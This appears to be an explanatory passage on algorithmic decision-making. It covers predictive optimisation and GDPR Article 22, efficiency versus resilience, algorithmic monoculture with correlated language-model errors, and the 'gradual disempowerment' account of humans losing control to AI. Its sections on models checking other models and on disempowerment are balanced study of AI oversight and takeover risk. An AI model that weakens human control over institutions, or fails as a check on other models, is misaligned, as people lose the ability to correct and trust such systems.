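Robodebt applied a fixed rule to past income. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises a different kind of system, which uses machine learning to predict something about a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. For example, a college might predict each applicant's first-year grades and admit those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a certain test score would not count, nor would training a model to imitate the college's admissions officers.

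The attraction is that policymakers seem to need only a target and enough data. Wang and colleagues found 47 possible examples in a review of 387 documents, chose eight with serious consequences, and tested each against seven objections:

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail because of predicted reoffending can make reoffending more likely |
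| The target differs from the goal | A health programme looked for patients in need by predicting their costs, which are lower for people with poor access to care |
| Training data differ from the cases at hand | In some places that used a pre-trial risk tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, a criminal risk tool with access to 137 |
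| Errors fall unevenly on different groups | COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones |
| Proper appeals use up the savings | Defendants could not correct the criminal history data that COMPAS used |
| People respond to the target | A proposed kidney allocation score would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys |

Better engineering can't remove the uneven errors, for an arithmetical reason. Suppose half of one group of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, and a fifth of another group of 1,000. A tool identifies 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the higher-rate group it flags 500 people, including 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, a false alarm rate of 40%. In the other group it flags 200 people, including 80 of the 800 who will not reoffend, a false alarm rate of 10%.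 While the groups' reoffending rates differ, no adjustment can equalise the share of reoffenders identified, the share of flagged people who reoffend and the false alarm rate all at once.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so the developer must justify each one. They don't call for a ban, and they accept that a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday is little cause for concern. As alternatives, they suggest simple published categories, evaluating the decision's effects as well as the prediction's accuracy, and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

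The evidence is uneven, and was only partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection. The paper attributes this largely to developers' secrecy and a lack of research. It also cites the Dutch affair as a case of an algorithm wrongly accusing 30,000 parents, which puts too much of the blame on the algorithm, given what the parliamentary inquiry found about laws, courts and officials.

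### How well people decide

The best reply to Wang and colleagues is that most of their objections also apply to human judgement. A judge who sets bail is also making a prediction. Her target is unclear, the cases she remembers are unrepresentative, and she can't publish her reasoning as a formula.

People often make less accurate predictions than mechanical methods do. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with mechanical ones. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies. Human decisions can also vary greatly depending on who makes them. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues report that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance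 with another in the same building. An applicant may have had a courteous hearing and a written explanation, but whether she was deported depended heavily on which judge she was assigned.

Institutions owe people accurate decisions. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on bail cases in New York City. They estimated that following its rankings could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. The estimate comes from a simulation and depends on inferring how jailed defendants would have behaved from similar defendants released by more lenient judges. Even if the true reduction were half as large, many people would be at home instead of in jail, and most of them would probably value that more than a judge's personal attention.

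Wang and colleagues answer part of this by pointing out that scoring formulas simple enough for a clerk to work out by hand often predict about as well as machine learning. An institution can therefore improve on intuition without using a model nobody understands. This is an argument against complex models, but not against prediction itself, because a simple formula can also predict the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues also say they found no real problem in which a prediction alone was enough to choose the best action. Defenders of prediction, by contrast, compare many policy decisions to taking an umbrella when rain is likely, where the forecast is enough to decide. A bail decision falls between the two, because the risk of a missed court date matters, but a text message reminder might reduce that risk more cheaply than detention.

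Their claim that appeals cancel out the savings is too general. In the benefit example, an office that checked every flag still avoided examining 93% of the files. The claim is more convincing where everybody gets a decision they can contest, as with bail, or where explaining the model takes an expert. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) is less sweeping and proposes questions for judging whether a particular predictive task is justified at all.

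### Whether people feel respected

For *AI Decision Making with Dignity?* (2022), Sarah Bankins, Paul Formosa and colleagues asked people to imagine decisions in six areas of personnel management, varying whether a human or an AI decided and whether the outcome was favourable. Participants generally felt more respectfully treated when a human decided. They also felt more respectfully treated when the outcome was favourable, and on some measures they preferred a favourable decision from an AI to an unfavourable one from a human.

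Formosa and colleagues used a similar design for health care in *Medical AI and human dignity* (2022). Participants again preferred human deciders and found the AI dehumanising. Their sense of respectful treatment depended more on who decided than on the outcome when the decision was a diagnosis, but more on the outcome when it was about allocating scarce medical resources. Benefit decisions look more like resource allocation, so whether a claimant feels respected may depend more on whether she gets the benefit than on whether a person or a machine decides.

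Some people prefer to have software make the decision. In the Alibaba warehouse experiment, pickers who thought software had assigned their work found the process fairer than those who thought a person had. The pickers were doing real jobs, whereas participants in the other two studies were reading about imaginary cases. However, a list of items to collect is much less personal than a diagnosis.

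None of these experiments varied whether people received reasons or could appeal, so they provide little evidence on two of the three claims. If a favourable outcome makes people feel respected, an office could raise its ratings by approving everyone.

### Article 22 and the right to an explanation

European law gives people some version of all three claims. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, she has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.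 Welfare decisions will often rely on this last exception, so a claimant's protection may depend on the safeguards her national parliament enacts.

The word "solely" seemed to let institutions avoid the rule by having a person approve whatever the software produced. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to grant a loan. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score like the Dutch one if officials relied on it heavily enough.

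An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her personal data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome, for example that she would have passed with a longer record at one address. If the company claims that this would reveal a trade secret, a court or regulator has to see the information and weigh the company's interests against hers. Such an explanation gives her something to contest, though it doesn't show that the criteria were fair.

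In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. The new wording would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company claim that automation was necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change is smaller than this objection suggests because the three permitted grounds would stay the same, but companies could use the contract ground much more easily.

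Member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft dated 20 February, appears to leave them out. The text was still under negotiation in March 2026, and the European Parliament also has to agree to any amendment.

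## Efficiency and the resilience of societies

To hear appeals properly, an office needs staff with time to read files and answer the telephone. Some of that time goes unused in an ordinary week, so a manager judged on throughput has a reason to cut this spare capacity, known as slack. Cutting it raises output while conditions stay normal, but the office copes much worse when conditions change.

### Waiting times in a busy office

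Suppose people arrive at random to see a single clerk, and their cases take random lengths of time. In the standard model of such a queue, if the clerk is busy for a share $\rho$ of the day, the average person spends

$$T = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

service times in the office, where a service time is the average length of one case. Waits grow so fast because the clerk can't save an idle half-hour from a quiet morning and spend it on the afternoon's crowd.

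| Share of the day the clerk is busy | Average time in the office | After a 5% rise in demand |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 service times | 6.25 service times |
| 95% | 20 service times | 400 service times |

If a case takes ten minutes, the extra demand adds about a quarter of an hour to the average visit in the quieter office. In the busier office, it increases the average visit from just over three hours to 67 hours.

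The figure of 400 is a long-run average, and the queue would grow too slowly to come near it during a brief surge. A shutdown is a more realistic test. If a computer failure closes each office for a day, people keep arriving, and afterwards the clerk can work through the backlog only when she would otherwise be idle. In the quieter office the backlog is 0.8 days of work and she has 0.2 days to spare each day, so she clears it in four days, compared with nineteen in the busier office.

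Slack reduces output, since the busier office serves 19% more people with the same clerk. But some changes shorten visits without reducing the number of people served. If two clerks are each busy 95% of the time and have separate queues, the average visit lasts 20 times as long as the service itself. If they share one queue, it lasts about 10 times as long, and nobody is left waiting for a clerk who has gone home ill. Managers have to choose between efficiency and resilience only after they have made all the changes of this kind.

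### Preparing for the wrong shock

Designers also protect systems against the shocks they expect, which can leave the systems robust to those shocks but fragile to others. Carlson and Doyle name this pattern in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* and model it with a forest on a grid, where a spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits. If a forester plants densely at random, fire can cross the whole forest. If she knows where sparks usually land, she can plant densely and put most of her firebreaks there. The trees left after an average fire can then fill more than 90% of the sites on the grid.

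Suppose a forest has 600 trees in the north and 600 in the south, and the forester has enough firebreaks to divide it into eight blocks. A spark burns the whole block it lands in. If 90% of sparks land in the north, the best layout has six small blocks in the north and two large ones in the south. The table shows how many trees an average fire destroys.

| Layout | 90% of sparks in the north | 90% of sparks in the south |
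|---|---|---|
| Six blocks in the north, two in the south | 120 | 280 |
| Four blocks in each half | 150 | 150 |

The optimised layout saves 30 trees per fire while the pattern holds, but loses an extra 130 if the pattern reverses. It is also sensitive to small mistakes, because a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers often guard against such surprises by accepting less than the maximum yield.

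They also warn that the model does not realistically represent any specific system, including forests. It explains how optimisation can produce brittleness, but can't be used to estimate how brittle a particular hospital or power grid is.

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi made a similar argument about the economy in *Efficiency vs. Resilience* (2020). He took up a question from the columnist William Galston, who had asked whether decades of pursuing efficiency had left the world more vulnerable to shocks. Galston reasoned that efficiency comes from adapting closely to present conditions, while resilience requires the capacity to adapt when they change. Vardi thought computer science also neglected resilience, because it teaches students to judge an algorithm by the time and memory it uses. For example, Google's original ranking method counted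 the links to a page, and website owners soon learned to manipulate it. Two years later, Vardi wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that he had "grossly underestimated" how much the obsession with efficiency had reduced resilience.

These are opinion columns, and a pandemic would have disrupted an economy with full warehouses too. Vardi's own examples also give his argument mixed support. Database designers have worked for decades on surviving crashes, and the frictionless computing he criticises let people work and see their friends during lockdowns.

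Toyota, which made lean production famous, shows that a firm can add slack selectively. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan cut off its supplies, the company had suppliers stockpile two to six months' worth of computer chips, as Reuters reported in 2021. During the 2021 chip shortage, it kept its factories running longer than many competitors, though it too had to cut production by the autumn.

### Forty road networks

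In *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017) used a computer model of 40 American urban areas to test whether cities where traffic normally flows best suffer most when roads close, as they would if efficiency always reduced resilience. They estimated how many hours a year the average rush-hour driver loses to traffic. Then they slowed a random 5% of road segments to 1 kilometre an hour and calculated the extra delay.

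The disruption increased delays by 9.5% in Los Angeles and 56% in San Francisco, although the two cities have similar delays on a normal day. In the model, drivers in Los Angeles spread out onto smaller roads, while those in San Francisco crowded onto the main highways. Virginia Beach, Providence and Jacksonville fitted the idea of a trade-off, because they normally have light traffic but had severe delays after a mild disruption.

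Across all 40 cities, though, there was no such trade-off, and the more efficient cities were, if anything, more resilient. In Ganin and colleagues' data, cities with more delay on ordinary days also tended to have more extra delay after a disruption (a moderate correlation of 0.49), although they describe efficiency and resilience as uncorrelated.

The disruptions were simulated, and the model was only moderately good at predicting actual delays in cities not used to calibrate it. It was far off for New York, where many commuters take the train. Comparing cities also can't show what would happen if one city removed its spare routes to save money. Still, the study is good evidence that an efficient system need not be fragile. Having alternative routes seems to matter more than how fast traffic moves on a normal day.

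### The CrowdStrike failure

An organisation with plenty of spare staff may still fail if they cannot work without a supplier that many other organisations also use. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. According to the company's analysis, the update made the software look for a twenty-first value where only twenty existed, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million machines.

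Microsoft estimated that the affected computers made up less than 1% of all Windows computers. The damage was widespread because airlines, banks and hospitals were among CrowdStrike's customers. Most general practices in England had trouble with their appointment and record systems, and some went back to paper. Technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines recovered sooner. The size of the loss therefore also depended on each company's preparations.

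CrowdStrike had a good reason to update every customer at once, because attackers change their methods quickly and a delay leaves computers exposed. If it had sent the update to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have received the new protection an hour later. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive updates.

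Each customer's choice of supplier may have been sensible. Suppose ten hospitals in a region each run their own computer system, which fails one day in 100. A supplier offers all of them a shared system that fails only one day in 1,000. Each hospital would have fewer failures if it switched. But when one of the separate systems fails, ambulances can take patients to the other nine hospitals, whereas when the shared system fails, no hospital in the region can take them. A hospital that measures only its own reliability will not take this into account.

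### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many institutions on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that has planted a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without an unexpected shock.

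In a simple example, two firms choose in random order, each hiring one person from the same applicants. One applicant is outstanding and the rest are ordinary. Each firm's own recruiter recognises the outstanding applicant 70% of the time and otherwise puts her at the bottom of the list. The recruiters make their mistakes independently. A vendor sells an algorithm that identifies her 85% of the time, but if both firms buy it, they get the same list. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

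| The firm uses | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| The algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both adopt it, each firm's chance of hiring the applicant falls from 45.5% to 42.5%. With two recruiters, the second can notice her if the first misses her, so one of the firms hires her 91% of the time. With the shared algorithm, a single mistake makes both firms reject her, and the chance that either hires her falls to 85%.

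Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under quite general conditions. In some standard models of ranking errors, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose even though it would leave both worse off. A much more accurate algorithm avoids the problem. In the example, both firms would gain if the algorithm recognised the best applicant more than 91% of the time.

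The losses also seem small. In one case with three applicants, the shared algorithm lowered the total quality of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's average fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another common description of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can get in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

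Besides average quality, another concern is that the same person may be rejected everywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this with real CVs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated.

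Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful human recruiters would have agreed about many of them too. The number of vacancies also stays the same, so each applicant who is rejected everywhere leaves more offers for others. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote the study, argued in earlier work that applicants may benefit on average, since those with several offers can choose the one they like best. An average benefit does little to help someone whom every model misjudges in the same way.

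### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies protects an institution only if the models fail in different cases. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On one leaderboard, where 71 models had answered more than 14,000 questions with three wrong options each, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from picking a wrong option at random. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had built the models.

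This matters when one model is used to check another. Suppose two models each misclassify 10% of medical reports, and a hospital asks a doctor to look only when they disagree. If their errors are independent and there are three possible wrong answers, the check misses about three mistakes in 1,000 reports. If both models are wrong on 5% of reports and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it misses 30. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading weaker models overrated them, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

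*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. These correlations are less alarming than they sound because the paper measures error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Three forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, since their errors would depend only on the outcomes. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

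A more general objection is that models may make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for all of them, just as two students can both miss the hardest question in an exam without copying from each other. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the leaderboard data in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* and allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

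Jo and colleagues do not conclude that monoculture is a myth, because their method infers difficulty from which questions the models get wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will classify the affected questions as hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared only after they added models from other companies. The data fit both shared blind spots and hard questions as explanations for the errors.

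For resilience, the cause of a shared failure may not matter. If a hospital's backup model fails on the same reports as its main model, the hospital has no backup on those reports, whether the cause is shared training data or an unusually difficult case. The hospital needs to know whether a doctor, or a quite different kind of system, would have got them right.

AI models can also make the wording of people's work more similar without narrowing their ideas. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science site, between 2019 and the middle of 2026. The wording of the code became more similar. For example, more contestants started their random number generators with 42, a programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel. But Burtch found no evidence that their approaches to the problems had converged. This is reassuring about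 the variety of ideas but less so about security, because programmers who copy the same lines may also copy the same flaw.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Shared suppliers and algorithms threaten sudden failures. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow one, in which competition for efficiency removes people from the institutions they depend on. Their argument has six premises:

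1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
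5. Problems in one system spread to others, for instance when a company uses its wealth to influence laws.
6. If enough of these systems drift away from what people want, humanity could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect its future.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose a government spends €1 billion on schools, which eventually raises workers' output by €3 billion. With taxes at 40%, it gets back €1.2 billion, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will build the schools. If machines come to do most of the work and better schooling adds only €1 billion to output, the government gets back €0.4 billion. Voters can still demand schools, but the government no longer has a financial reason to provide them.

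Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Governments also rely on people to keep order. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who knows this has to be careful. Automated security forces would remove that limit.

All of this can happen without anyone intending it. A bank that has a person approve each loan will lose customers to one that answers in seconds, and a country that automates its army puts pressure on its neighbours to do the same. Similarly, on a small scale, human review declined at the software company where engineers had to double their output of code, although nobody had told them to review less.

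At first, people might grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In their simplified model of automation, wages rise for a while and then collapse before machines can do everything. In the later stage, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford land, energy or food because machines could use the same resources more profitably.

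Obvious remedies can shift the problem to another part of society. If machines take most jobs, a state could tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring disempowerment, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

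### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on *Against Predictive Optimization*, reject the view of AI behind this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will face similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI systems.

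They also doubt that competition rewards companies for giving up control. A system that nobody can supervise is unreliable, so it loses customers and attracts regulators. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have fallen behind.

The research on programmers partly supports them. Demirer and colleagues found that developers with AI tools produced far more code but released only 30% more software, because people still had to review the code and launch the software. But a long delay is compatible with a gradual process, and the delay helps only if people use the time. The argument from competition is also weaker where failures are hard to see. A car crash makes the news, whereas a benefits office that slowly stops listening to claimants may look like a success if its costs are falling.

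The deeper disagreement is over whether an organisation that keeps people in charge can go on competing with one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor think it usually can, because human control makes AI more useful. Kulveit and colleagues think that at some point human control will only slow AI down. The answer may differ between industries, and evidence from today's tools can't settle the question for much more capable systems.

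*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in scenarios of this kind because they assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their power. That combination is questionable because data centres need electricity, planning permission and investors, and a society in which millions of people are losing their livelihoods may stop providing them. Such a crisis could halt the process, though it might do a great deal of damage first.

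The comparison with oil states is also disputed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades and found that resource wealth did not generally make them less democratic, though other political scientists still think that oil helps autocrats survive. If established institutions can protect people whose taxes the state doesn't need, the deliberate half of the second premise may be stronger than Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

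The treatment of pensioners doesn't show what would happen to a whole population that the economy and the state no longer needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. But pensioners have children who work and will grow old themselves, and human officials count their votes.

A further reply is that people could use AI to protect themselves. A citizen with a trustworthy assistant could understand a complicated law, or discover that a company was lobbying against her interests. This would help with problems that persist because people don't notice them. It would help less when everyone sees the problem but anyone who acts alone would lose out, as with the bank that would lose its customers if it kept human approval.

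### Paying for slack

A company that keeps spare capacity pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. An airline that maintains a second booking system can avoid stranding its passengers overnight when the first one fails, but competitors without a backup can offer cheaper tickets the rest of the year. Markets therefore tend to provide too little spare capacity, which is the main argument for requiring it by law.

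The EU has done this for finance through its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The act requires banks and insurers to record which technology suppliers they depend on, test their systems and plan how to leave an important supplier. In November 2025 European regulators named 19 suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, as critical to the financial system and placed them under direct oversight. This addresses the risk that many firms depend on the same suppliers, which no single bank can see from its own records. The act does not cover airlines or doctors' surgeries, which were among the main victims of the CrowdStrike failure.

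Other proposals aim to prepare households for emergencies. The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 encouraged people to keep enough supplies to manage for 72 hours without help. Sweden's central bank has pressed banks and shops to let people pay by card for food and medicine when the network is down. These measures are cheap and useful in almost any emergency, but they depend on people trusting official advice, and political hostility can make that harder.

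The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries and international organisations support, recommends building resilience because safeguards on AI systems will sometimes fail. Its suggestions include strengthening critical infrastructure and preparing institutions to respond to new threats. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, and prefer it to restricting powerful models to a few companies because that would create single points of failure. These policies are designed mostly for shocks, and measures such as storing three days of water don't address slower changes, such as a state gradually ceasing to need its citizens.

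Automation can also provide resilience. When a windstorm hit Chattanooga, Tennessee, in July 2012, automatic switches on the power lines isolated the damaged sections and sent electricity around them. According to the US Department of Energy, this reduced the number of customers with a lasting power cut from about 80,000 to under 40,000 and helped the utility finish its repairs about 17 hours sooner. During Japan's 2011 earthquake, sensors triggered the brakes on bullet trains before the strongest shaking arrived, and none of the trains carrying passengers derailed. Ganin and colleagues similarly argue that telling drivers about other routes restores part of the traffic long before anyone has cleared the blocked roads.

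In each case, the automation reacts faster than people could or provides another way of doing the job, but it can also create a new dependence. If all the drivers in a city follow the same navigation app, it may send them down the same side street. A power company that relies on automatic switches still needs crews who know how to restore the lines by hand. Practice drills would maintain that skill, but they take crews away from other work, and a company that measures only the number of jobs completed will count the drills as lost time.
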